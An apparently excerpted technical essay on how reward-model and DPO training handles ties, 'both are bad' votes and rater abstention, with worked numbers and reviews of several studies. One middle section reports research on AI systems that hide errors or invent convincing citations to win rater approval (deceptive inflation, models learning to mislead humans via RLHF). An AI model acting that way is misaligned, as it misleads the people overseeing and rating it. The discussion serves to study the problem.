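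P(A wins) = Φ², P(B wins) = (1 − Φ)², P(draw) = 2Φ(1 − Φ)

Davidson's formula with δ = 2 gives the same probabilities as treating each vote as two independent rounds, with a draw when each side wins one. Two equal models would then draw half the time. If one model won twice as many decisive votes as the other, 49% of all votes would be draws. On Arena, ties and "both are bad" votes together make up only 36% of votes.

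If draws did follow this rule, half-wins would cut every margin in half. This would be harmless, because rescaling the ratings would undo it. Half-wins cause a problem when the share of votes without a winner differs between pairs or over time. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) notes that under Davidson's formula, the ratio of strengths implied by a given score depends on the number of draws. The table shows this for two models whose decisive votes always split two to one. It uses Elo points, where a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one.

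| Votes without a winner | Rating gap with half-wins | Rating gap from decisive votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 120 |
| 30% | 83 | 120 |
| 44% | 66 | 120 |

The step from 30% to 44% is about as large as the rise in "both are bad" votes during 2024. When these votes count as half a win for each model, a change in voters' absolute standards therefore makes two unchanged models look closer together, even though people's preferences between them have not changed.

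The treatment of ties has little effect on the order of the models, but it affects the size of their leads more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's ratings correlate at 0.999 with ratings from decisive votes alone. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, 30 ways of fitting the votes, including different treatments of ties, put at least 98% of model pairs in the same order, and most of the changes were among the lower-ranked models. In Lee's data, the lead at the 10th percentile of pairs shrank from 13.3 points to 10.5 when ties counted as half a vote for each side.

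Half-wins can still be defended. If A beats B ten times, loses five times and draws 985 times, counting only the decisive votes makes A twice as strong as B, which seems wrong for two models that people can hardly tell apart. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* takes this view and cites the statistician H. A. David, who questioned why draws should have no effect on the gap between two players. In this example, half-wins give a margin of 0.01, which fairly reflects how little a typical user would gain by switching.

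That defense of counting a vote as half a win for each answer applies to ties but not to "both are bad" votes, because only a tie is a judgment that the two answers are about equal. A voter who would score the answers 4 and 6, and considers anything below 7 bad, can vote "both are bad" without judging them equal. Counting that vote as half a win for each answer records a judgment the voter never made.

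## Answers the rater cannot check

A visitor to Arena who can't tell which of two answers is right may well vote for a tie. This visitor would put the odds at 50–50, and so would one who found the answers equally good. An afternoon of research could bring the first visitor close to certainty but would leave the second at 50–50. A target of t = 0.5 records the same odds for both visitors and loses this difference.

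### Two claims about lithium

In an invented example, a man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A tells him to avoid it, because ibuprofen can raise the lithium in his blood to a harmful level, and cites an old case report. Answer B tells him the combination is safe at ordinary doses and cites a trial, with a journal name and a sample size. A is right, and B's trial doesn't exist. The rater has three minutes, no training in pharmacology and no access to either journal.

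Suppose that other pairs about medicines have already led the reward model to score A two points above B. If the developer stores this pair as a tie, training applies a downward push of 0.38 to the margin, toward equal scores for a correct warning and a dangerous mistake. If the developer leaves the pair out, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, the margin stays at 2. If the form forces a choice, the effect depends on how raters choose when they can't tell which answer is right. If 70% of them pick B because it looks better researched, the best-fitting margin is −0.85 and the average downward push at a margin of 2 is 0.58.

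The treatments also differ in how they affect the labels from raters who could judge the pair. Suppose 100 people rate it. Twenty know something about drug interactions, and 18 of those pick A. The other 80 can't tell which response is better.

| What happens to the 80 who can't tell | A's share | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| They abstain, and the developer leaves them out | 18 of 20 | 2.20 |
| The developer stores each as t = 0.5 | 58 of 100 | 0.32 |
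| They must choose, and flip a coin | 58 of 100 | 0.32 |
| They must choose, and 70% pick B | 42 of 100 | −0.32 |

When raters must choose one answer and a fake citation is convincing, the developer trains the model to prefer the false claim, even though nine in ten of the informed raters chose the true one.

The half label does no harm if the reward model, like the rater, can't distinguish a real citation from a fake one. Across thousands of pairs like this one, answer A would be correct half the time, so the model's best margin would be 0 anyway. But the model's earlier training probably included a good deal of pharmacology, so it may well be able to identify the correct answer. If it can, the half label trains it away from a correct preference.

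Leaving the pair out carries some risk, because the reward model's scores for these answers then depend on what it learned from other pairs. If answers with precise citations usually won those pairs, and deserved to, the model will score B higher for its invented trial, and there will be no label to correct the error.

A rater can also mistake a comparison with a clear winner for one they can't check. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built two versions of legal questions, one with the passage that settles the question and nine irrelevant passages, and the other with ten irrelevant passages. When the passages didn't contain the answer, a response that said so counted as better than one that answered anyway. A rater who can see that the supplied sources leave the question open should therefore prefer the response that says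 so. The insufficient-evidence label is for the lithium case, where sources would settle the matter but this rater can't use them.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a reward model learns from raters who don't see everything. Their rater looks at a record of each outcome, considers what might have produced it, and averages the value of those possibilities. Call this average V. The rater then chooses by the usual formula, with a constant β for how reliably the choice follows V:

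P(rater picks A) = σ(β(V_A − V_B))

A rater who knows that both outcomes are worth 5 has V_A = V_B. So does a rater who thinks each outcome is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Under the formula, both raters choose each outcome half the time, so their labels can't be used to distinguish a rater who knows the outcomes are equal from one who doesn't know which is better.

With enough comparisons, the reward model recovers V (how good an outcome looks to the rater), and training then maximizes it. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a software assistant that can hide error messages, so that a failed installation leaves an empty log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the machine alone is worth 0. A visible error then scores −5. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, the empty log scores −0.5. Hiding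 the error therefore raises the score by 4.5 points without fixing the installation. For a suspicious rater who puts the chance at 90%, hiding it raises the score by only 0.5 points.

If raters distrust a log with no output, the assistant does better by printing a long one to prove that it did the work, even when they would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hidden error deceptive inflation. Suppose one policy is best in the rater's view but not truly best, and another is truly best but ranks lower in the rater's view. Lang and colleagues prove that if the record depends only on what happened, with no randomness, the first policy must show overjustification, deceptive inflation or both, compared with the second. The same result holds for DPO.

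A learning algorithm can do better if it is told what the rater believes. This produced the best behavior in three of four small simulations where ordinary training had gone wrong. Even unlimited data would not fix the fourth, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off. The algorithm can therefore learn only the average value of those two outcomes from the rater's comparisons.

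A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), suggests a simpler step for some cases: give the reward model only what the rater saw, so that it can't attach the rater's approval to events the rater never knew about. The reward model may still need the whole history of what the rater saw, since *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) warns that a model given only the current observation can be unable to represent the right reward. Neither step helps with the lithium pair, where the reward model is already given the same text as the rater, and the rater lacks the knowledge to judge it. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the problem arises wherever raters are seriously uncertain, including about the future, and proposes collecting judgments after people have seen the outcome, when they are harder to influence.

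Lang and colleagues assume that the rater always chooses, so their theorem doesn't cover abstention. An insufficient-evidence button would remove the empty logs only if raters noticed that something might be missing. The rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% would probably not press it.

### More persuasive errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show how large the problem can get. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and had people check the models' output before and after training. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a roughly 5,000-token passage was right, while the model argued for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

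| | Reading, reward model trained for the task | Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, and raters did not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model invented statistics and quotations that readers found convincing. One of its programs passed all four tests that a rater wrote, but only 26.8% of the full test set.

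The form offered "I'm not sure", which the analysis counted as disagreeing with the model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for being right, its explanations stayed unconvincing and many readers chose "unsure". When they trained it with a reward that imitated human approval, more readers endorsed wrong answers with full confidence. This suggests that persuasive answers make people less likely to choose "unsure". If so, raters would not use an insufficient-evidence option for some of the errors where it is most needed.

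The cause of the effect is in dispute. The ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the story. The model being trained was given so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. With both problems fixed and a newer base model, training on the Arena-based reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the text still missing, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The re-examination did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, for which about a third of the prompts were missing their endings. According to the article, Wen's team regards the limited information as a deliberate part of the design, since real raters can't read long references either.

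So the study provides little evidence about ordinary training in which the judge can see the source. It provides more evidence about training in which the judge can't check an answer and must score it anyway. In that setting, the model got no better at the task, but its arguments won more approval. The human ratings also hold regardless of what made the arguments persuasive. But no version of the experiment compared training on labels with and without abstentions, so it doesn't measure how much an abstention option would help.

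Errors can become harder to spot even when training doesn't reward persuasion. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images, using reference answers instead of human approval. Ten people then looked for mistakes in one model's image descriptions, without knowing which version had written them. They caught 70% of the mistakes the model made before training and 60% of those it made after. This is probably because training removed more of the obvious errors. It eliminated 58% of this model's errors on claims that people find easy to check, but only 36% on claims they find hard. When the researchers penalized wrong answers more heavily on questions that fewer people had judged correctly, detection rose to 77.2%. The study had only ten participants, but the pattern implies that raters will need to abstain more often as models improve.

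### The third label in fact-checking

Fact-checkers have long used a label for missing evidence. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators check 185,445 short claims against Wikipedia and mark each one as supported, refuted or "not enough info". About 26% of the claims got the third label.

Five people labeled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.68. If those claims had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, two annotators gave the same label about 80% of the time. The researchers also checked 227 examples themselves and found 91.2% fully correct. Only four had the wrong label, and most of the faults were in the sentences that annotators had chosen as evidence. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had much lower agreement, but they used a different statistic and a harder task than FEVER, whose claims are about nine words long and concern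 a single fact. FEVER's kappa also covers all three labels together, so it doesn't measure agreement on "not enough info" in particular.

A strict rule may have helped. The guidelines told annotators to choose "not enough info" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian", even though Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer and most people would take that to refute the claim. They were to do so because a person can hold two citizenships and they had to set aside their own knowledge of the world. Preference guidelines would need a similar, though probably less literal, rule about how much checking is enough.

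FEVER's "not enough info" label means that nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim. Some of these labels may be wrong because the annotator stopped looking, since annotators working at normal speed found about 72% of the evidence sentences that experts with no time limit found. FEVER records problems with the claim or the annotator separately, with 1% of claims skipped and another 6.6% flagged as too vague. An insufficient-evidence option in preference annotation covers both a source that doesn't settle the question and a rater who doesn't know enough to judge, and a short reason field would separate the two.

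Claims marked "not enough info" also gave the developers less to train on, because they came with no evidence sentences. The developers had to add irrelevant sentences, chosen at random or from a related page, before a system could learn the category. In robotics, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) likewise calls for training with missing camera views, so that an evaluator can report insufficient evidence separately from a low score. Without such training, most of the paper's evaluators that were queried with pairs still reported progress when no camera showed the task.

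### Skipped pairs are the hard ones

Abstention removes some kinds of pairs more than others. If raters skip 5% of 800 everyday pairs and 60% of 200 pairs that need specialist knowledge, 760 everyday pairs and 80 specialist pairs remain, and the specialist share falls from 20% to under 10%.

The developer can correct the share by counting each remaining specialist label two and a half times, but this doesn't make up for the skipped pairs, which differ from the others on their topic. Raters skip the pairs in which they can't see what is wrong. The specialist pairs that remain are those with an error plain enough for a layperson to see and those whose rater was too confident to skip. A reward model trained on them learns that crude medical errors are bad but gets no examples of subtle ones, however heavily the developer weights the remaining labels. Only new labels on the skipped pairs can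 fill that gap, which usually means paying a specialist.

Other kinds of filtering can also change results substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from judgments of harm, which flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were random noise, the averages should hardly have moved. Franzone and colleagues compared 3,600 pairs of legal responses and dropped every tie, leaving 1,220. For questions that the passages couldn't answer, they checked only whether a response abstained, so pairs of invented answers always tied and were dropped, even if one answer was far worse.

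A team should at least measure quality before the hard items drop out. Pang and colleagues used a training method that discards questions on which the model's attempts are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. They set the penalty for hard-to-spot errors using all the questions, before discarding any. When they set it using only the questions that training kept, accuracy on hard-to-check claims fell by 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. For preference labels, the equivalent is to report skip rates by topic and to test the reward model on a sample of skipped pairs labeled by someone qualified.

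### Paying raters to skip

Raters also need a reason to press the button. Suppose a rater earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for skipping. If she is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 75%. Below that, skipping pays. If a wrong answer costs only 1 point, answering earns 2p − 1. On a two-way choice, the answer that seems likelier to her has a probability of at least 50%, so this is never negative and skipping never pays.

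The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues worked under a rule of this kind. They earned $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one made with full confidence, and $2 for "unsure". Someone with no idea would average $5 by claiming certainty. The researchers say they meant to discourage "unsure" and that readers should treat the recorded confidence with caution. The number of "unsure" replies probably also understates how often the programmers couldn't tell.

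Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, looked for a payment rule that makes people skip a question exactly when their confidence is below a chosen threshold T. The employer hides some check questions with known answers among the rest. The bonus starts at a fraction of the maximum, and each correct answer to a check question multiplies it by 1/T. Skipping a check question leaves the bonus unchanged, and answering one wrong reduces it to zero. With T at 75%, three check questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 34 cents and rises to 45, 60 and 80 with each correct check answer.

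A simpler rule with the same threshold adds 27 cents for each right answer and 20 for each skip, but it affects people quite differently.

| Behavior on the three check questions | Adding, cents | Multiplying, cents |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 80 | 80 |
| Skips all | 60 | 34 |
| Flips a coin each time (average) | 40 | 10 |
| Two right, one wrong | 53 | 0 |

Shah and Zhou prove that multiplying is the only rule that gives the right incentive and also pays the minimum to someone whose every attempted check answer is wrong. They also prove that no rule with the right incentive can pay only the minimum to someone who skips everything. A team that wants honest abstentions therefore has to pay something for them, and must use something other than the payment rule to detect raters who skip questions just to collect that pay.

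They tried the rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with 35 workers for each arrangement in each task. Workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers using a form that had no skip button and paid a fixed amount per correct answer. In the five multiple-choice tasks, the researchers also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote. The skip version usually had the lower error rate, often by half or more, even though it had fewer answers to combine. Its total pay was similar or lower.

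The experiment changed the form and the payment together, so it can't show that the multiplicative payment rule mattered. Shah and Zhou doubt that moderate changes in the amounts would have altered the results, because workers met the scheme only briefly. A visible button and a warning about wrong answers may account for most of the effect. The rule also penalizes careful raters. With three checks, a rater who is right on 95% of the questions she attempts would still lose the whole bonus about one time in seven.

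Any such rule works only as far as the checks catch wrong answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) encountered a similar problem when rewarding a language model for replying "I don't know". Raising the credit for that reply to 0.85 was a poor substitute for a stricter automated judge, and the paper concludes that a judge of that size without reference answers has to be strict to teach abstention. A lenient judge rewards guessing too much. If it passes every right answer and 90% of wrong ones, a model that is right only 20% of the time averages 0.92 by answering, compared with 0.85 for "I don't know".

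The check pairs for raters must therefore include some like the lithium pair, where a pharmacist has settled the winner and the wrong answer looks convincing. If every check pair has an obvious error, a rater can guess on the hard pairs at no risk. Pairs that differ only in taste have no correct answer, and paying raters to match an answer key on those would teach them to guess what the employer likes.

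## Training experiments that give ties and rejected pairs their own treatment

Once raters have marked some pairs as ties, the developer has to decide how to handle them in training. Many developers drop them. Chen and colleagues quote the makers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar responses before running DPO. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) also discards ties and lists this among its method's limitations. A developer can instead name a winner anyway, store the tie as t = 0.5, or use a loss that gives ties their own probability. Most of the experiments below were designed to test that loss, but they provide better evidence that naming a winner does harm.

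### One loss under three names

Three groups have put the Rao–Kupper tie formula into DPO. Chen and colleagues call the result DPO-RK, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, named theirs after the paper's title, and Liu and colleagues call theirs TDPO. All three start from the ordinary DPO margin m. For a decisive label the loss is −log σ(m − log θ), so the margin has to clear the threshold log θ before the loss gets small. For a tie it is

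−log σ(m − log θ) − log σ(−m − log θ) − log(θ² − 1)

As m rises, the first term falls and the second rises, so their sum is lowest at m = 0. The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training.

If θ is close to 1, this tie loss is twice the loss for t = 0.5. Giving ties their own probability therefore amounts to using a half label with extra weight and adding an offset to the wins. The groups chose quite different values of θ.

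| Loss | θ | Chance that equal answers tie | Upward push from a win at margin 0 | Downward push from a tie at margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, ties at t = 0.5 | – | – | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| TODO | 1.65 | 24% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| DPO-RK | 3 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| TDPO | 5 | 67% | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Chen and colleagues also built DPO-D from Davidson's formula, again assuming that equal answers tie half the time. The probability of a win is then σ(m/2)² and the probability of a tie is 2σ(m/2)σ(−m/2). This is the same two-round rule that makes half-wins correct in chess ratings. Taking logarithms gives exactly twice the ordinary DPO loss at half the margin, with every tie stored as t = 0.5, so DPO-D with β = 1 is DPO with half labels and β = 0.5. The doubling should matter little, because the optimizer they used rescales each update. The paper presents DPO-D as a new method, but its results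 also show how plain half labels perform.

### Near-equal translations and summaries

For translation, Chen and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with seven billion parameters. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human reference. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. Ordinary DPO treated the higher-scoring translation in a tied pair as the winner. Half of the training pairs were ties.

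The table pairs each DPO-D run on Chinese–English with the equivalent ordinary DPO run. The two runs differ only in whether a tie gets a winner or a half label. Drift is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output has moved from the reference model's. The model scored 61.6 before preference training.

| β in ordinary DPO | BLEURT, ties get a winner | Drift | BLEURT, ties get t = 0.5 | Drift |
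|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.0 | 51.3 | 66.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.2 | 66.6 | 36.4 | 67.1 | 17.0 |
| 0.3 | 66.6 | 26.2 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| 0.4 | 66.6 | 18.2 | 67.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 66.4 | 15.5 | 67.0 | 10.1 |

If the winners are close to random, the gap of 0.3 to 0.6 points is roughly the loss caused by their noise. The gap is small and comes from a single random seed, but it has the same sign in every row.

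DPO-RK did no better than half labels. Its best score was also 67.1, at a drift of 11.7. Ordinary DPO trained on only the clear pairs reached 67.1 too, but with a drift of 29.0. This excludes a run at β = 0.1 that scored higher by producing translations three times too long. Chen and colleagues conclude that modeling ties gives the same quality with less drift. But they stopped raising β for the clear-pairs model at 1.55, before its score began to fall, so a higher β might have reduced its drift without lowering its score.

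The French–English results are less favorable to the tie-aware losses. The best BLEURT scores of the four approaches are within 0.2 points of each other. Most of the DPO-RK models produced translations 20% to 57% longer than the references, which suggests the repetitive padding that BLEURT fails to penalize. Ordinary DPO with β at 0.7 or above produced translations of about the right length, with or without ties in the data.

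The summarization experiment gives better support. It used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and the TL;DR dataset, in which people had made forced choices between summaries of forum posts. Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model on the whole dataset, then relabeled the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, or 15% of all pairs. The reward model PairRM compared each system's summaries with 256 written by people. At a drift of about 6, DPO on the clear pairs won 59.0% of the comparisons, DPO-RK 65.6% and DPO-D 64.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, but neighboring settings show the same advantage. The advantage disappears if drift doesn't matter, since DPO on clear pairs and DPO-D both peaked at 71.5%.

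The same experiment tests whether a forced choice on a near-tie reflects a weak but useful preference. Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained ordinary DPO again. The win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, so the original choices had apparently taught the model nothing useful. In all three settings that allow the comparison, half labels at a matching β gave a higher win rate than the original choices, by one point in one setting and more than eight in the other two.

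Dropping ties also makes a DPO model's margins less reliable on near-equal pairs, which these quality scores don't measure. On new pairs of near-equal translations, the DPO model trained only on clear pairs produced margins with a standard deviation of 13.2 at β = 0.1, about the same as on clear pairs. Its average margin on ties was close to zero only because large errors in both directions canceled. At β = 1, where the model translated well, the standard deviation was still 7.9. Adding ties with a named winner cut the standard deviation at β = 0.1 to 4.8, while DPO-D cut it to 2.0 and DPO-RK to 1.3. A team that uses the margins, for instance to decide which pairs need another rater, has a reason to keep its ties.

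### Gains that appear without any ties

Guo and colleagues took their ties from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each answer. They counted two answers as tied if their scores were equal, which made 17.0% of the dataset's pairs ties. In one tied pair, both answers correctly say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and both have a score of 8.5.

They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs, replacing 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the clear pairs with ties. Ordinary DPO treated one answer in each tie as the winner, so they tested both losses with and without ties to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. The scores below are from MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10.

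| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

On Mistral, TODO scores 0.28 higher than DPO without any ties in the data, and adding ties lowers both methods' scores. TODO's lead there comes from the offset it applies to wins, which amounts to DPO with a threshold. On Llama 3, the offset alone adds 0.05. Replacing 20% of the clear pairs with ties raises TODO's score by 0.17, but replacing 10% or 30% lowers it slightly, a pattern that looks more like chance than an effect of ties.

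Results on the paper's other benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions, are just as erratic. With no ties in the training data, TODO led DPO on Mistral by 4.8 points, mainly because DPO fell 3.1 points below the model it started from. With 10% ties, DPO recovered and the lead shrank to half a point. Both methods also used the same settings, so tuning DPO separately might have narrowed the gap.

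### Ties that a language model picked

Liu and colleagues used two language models to find HH-RLHF pairs whose answers were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3-70B labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2-72B labeled 3,553. They trained Pythia-2.8B on mixtures with different shares of ties, once with TDPO and once with ordinary DPO on the original forced labels. The model that had not labeled the ties judged the results. TDPO's win rate over DPO rose with the share of ties and was clearly above 50% when all the pairs were ties.

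A tie has no effect in DPO until other pairs have moved its margin. In that last result, TDPO had only ties to learn from, so it left the model unchanged. It beat DPO because the starting model was better than one trained on a few thousand forced choices between near-equal answers. This is more evidence against naming a winner in such pairs, but it doesn't show that a model learns anything useful from ties.

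The paper also tests a correction for datasets without ties, which subtracts the predicted bias from each margin before computing the loss. This is meant to undo the shrinkage that coin flips cause. With θ = 5, the accuracy of the small Pythia-160M rose from 53.3% to 60.4%, and Pythia-2.8B beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% or 53.7% of the decided comparisons, depending on the judge. Ties can't explain these gains, and the correction probably doesn't work as intended either. The bias is negative when the margin is positive, so subtracting it widens the margin used in the loss, and the fitted margin ends up narrower. By the paper's own theorem, a true margin of 1 would be estimated at about 0.33 with the correction and 0.58 without it.

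### Ties that people marked

The main weakness of all this work is that the ties mostly didn't come from annotators who could choose a tie. Chen and colleagues say they knew of no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties, and Liu and colleagues call the lack of human-labeled ties their main limitation. The substitutes differ from human ties in ways that could matter. Two samples from one translation model with nearly the same BLEURT score may be almost the same sentence, whereas people also mark ties between very different answers. Equal scores are also a poor substitute, as the forced comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference suggested.

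In one test with human votes, Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on two sets of Chatbot Arena votes, one with 17% ties and one with none, and measured how often each model picked the winner in new pairs. The table includes every threshold for which they report a completed run on both sets.

| Method | Trained without ties | Trained with 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, ties get a winner | 77.5% | 76.3% |
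| TODO, log θ = 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| TODO, log θ = 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| TODO, log θ = 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| TODO, log θ = 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

The best result comes from a threshold of 0.1, which is so low that equal answers would tie only 5% of the time. At that threshold the loss is very nearly ordinary DPO with half labels at double weight, so the result is again evidence for half labels more than for a special tie formula. Without ties, the loss at this threshold hardly differs from DPO's, yet accuracy was 0.7 points lower on the Arena votes and 0.8 points higher on UltraFeedback, which gives a rough idea of the noise. TODO with ties beats DPO with named winners by more than these differences at three of the four thresholds, but its lead over DPO with the ties left out is at most one point.

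A larger set of human-labelled ties exists for video. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the TDPO group, hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of generated videos on visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, with a tie option for each. They trained two versions of a reward model, VideoReward, under the same settings, one with the Bradley–Terry loss and one with the Rao–Kupper loss at θ = 5. On held-out pairs, the Bradley–Terry version gave many ties a sizeable margin, while the Rao–Kupper version kept the margins for ties near zero and still separated the clear pairs.

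This result repeats, with human labels and video, what Chen and colleagues found for margins on tied translations. It doesn't show how much the formula contributes, because a half label would also have pulled the margins on ties toward zero. The annotators also scored each video separately, and Liu, Liu and colleagues note that people could still tell apart two videos with identical scores. This is another reason to distrust ties made from equal scores.

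Later work has adopted the video tie loss more often than it has tested it. *Reward Lightning* uses the loss. *IsoVRBench* (2026), an independent benchmark, found VideoReward the most accurate of nine models, at 73.6%, counting only the pairs where each model chose a winner. But it did not test a version of VideoReward trained without the tie loss, so the ranking could be due to the training data or another part of the design.

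*RENEW* (2026) compares dropping ties with storing them as t = 0.5, and repeats each run with five random seeds. The task is far from chat, as the models predict what happens next in simple puzzle games, and a pair is a tie when both predictions have exactly the same error. Including ties lowered the final error in three of six comparisons, raised it in two and made no difference in one. Most of the changes were within the margin of error, and dropping ties remains the paper's default.

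More than one group has found that naming a winner in a tied pair usually makes DPO worse, though not in every test, and that a loss accounting for ties brings the margins of tied pairs close to zero. These findings are fairly modest, and there is much less evidence that keeping ties produces a better model than dropping them. Chen and colleagues found a benefit from keeping ties for summaries at low drift, but Guo and colleagues' results on Llama 3 and on Arena votes are too close to the noise to confirm it.

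Other signals of a weak preference may be more useful than ties. Kaufmann and colleagues train a reward model to give wider margins to pairs on which raters agreed more. With MultiPref's four labels per pair, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 reward-model test by 3.0 points over the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over 30 seeds. Using the raters' own grades of "slight" and "clear" instead gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

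### When both answers fail

None of these losses can use a "both flawed" label, because they too depend only on the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model trained on comparisons as "not an absolute measurement device". The model therefore needs something outside the pair to measure the answers against.

With the imaginary bad model of Frick and colleagues, the loss for a "both are bad" vote is log(1 + a + b), where a and b are e raised to the scores of answers A and B. Its slope with respect to A's score is a/(1 + a + b). If a = 8 and b = 4, the slope is 0.62 for A's score and 0.31 for B's, so the vote lowers both scores, as it should. It also narrows the margin between them, although the voter did not say which answer was better. A reward model for single answers could use the same loss.

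Another solution is to stop training on pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from single answers that someone has marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It compares DPO's score for the answer, s, with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. Leaving out the weights that balance the two kinds of label, the loss is

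1 − σ(s − z) for an acceptable answer

1 − σ(z − s) for an unacceptable one

KTO treats a "both flawed" pair as two unacceptable answers. At the start of training, s and z are both zero, so each answer gets a downward push of 0.25, whereas a tie gets none. The push fades when s is far above z, meaning that the model strongly favors an answer labeled unacceptable. At s − z = 4 it is only 0.02, compared with 0.98 for the usual logistic loss. This protects KTO against wrong labels, but a correct label also has almost no effect on an unacceptable answer that the model has come to favor.

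In Guo and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B picked the winner in new pairs less often when trained with KTO than with DPO (74.8% against 77.5% on Arena votes without ties). This isn't a fair test of absolute verdicts, because the task was to predict winners. If the researchers labelled every losing answer unacceptable, as is usual when training with KTO on pairs, the model would also have learned to avoid good answers that lost to better ones.

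The remaining approach keeps the pairwise loss but changes the pairs. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, had people mark single generated videos as pass or fail on one criterion at a time, such as whether the motion is physically plausible. They collected 250,000 videos for training this way. They then paired the videos themselves, often across different prompts:

- A pass against a fail is a win for the pass (t = 1).
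- Two passes are a tie (t = 0.5).
- Two fails never form a pair.

Applied to text, this method would rank the answer that cooked rice keeps for two weeks below any accepted answer, even one to a different prompt, such as a question about freezing bread. This gives the reward model the comparison that a "both flawed" label implies but the original pair doesn't contain. The method requires a separate reward model because DPO's score leaves out a prompt-dependent term that cancels only when both answers belong to the same prompt. Cross-prompt pairs also carry a risk if some prompts are harder than others, since the model could lower its loss by scoring the prompt instead of the answer.

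Lian and colleagues leave out pairs in which both videos fail, because two bad videos may not be equally bad. They argue that calling these pairs ties would make the reward model worse at telling videos apart. They give pairs in which both videos pass a label of one half, to keep the two scores close. Training on wins alone doesn't limit how far one acceptable video can outscore another, and a generator trained on those scores will learn to produce the highest-scoring videos, even when an irrelevant feature caused the high scores.

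This makes sense for a criterion like "no deformed limbs", where one pass is no better than another. It would be a poor choice for helpfulness, because a barely acceptable answer and an excellent one would both pass, and training would push their scores together.

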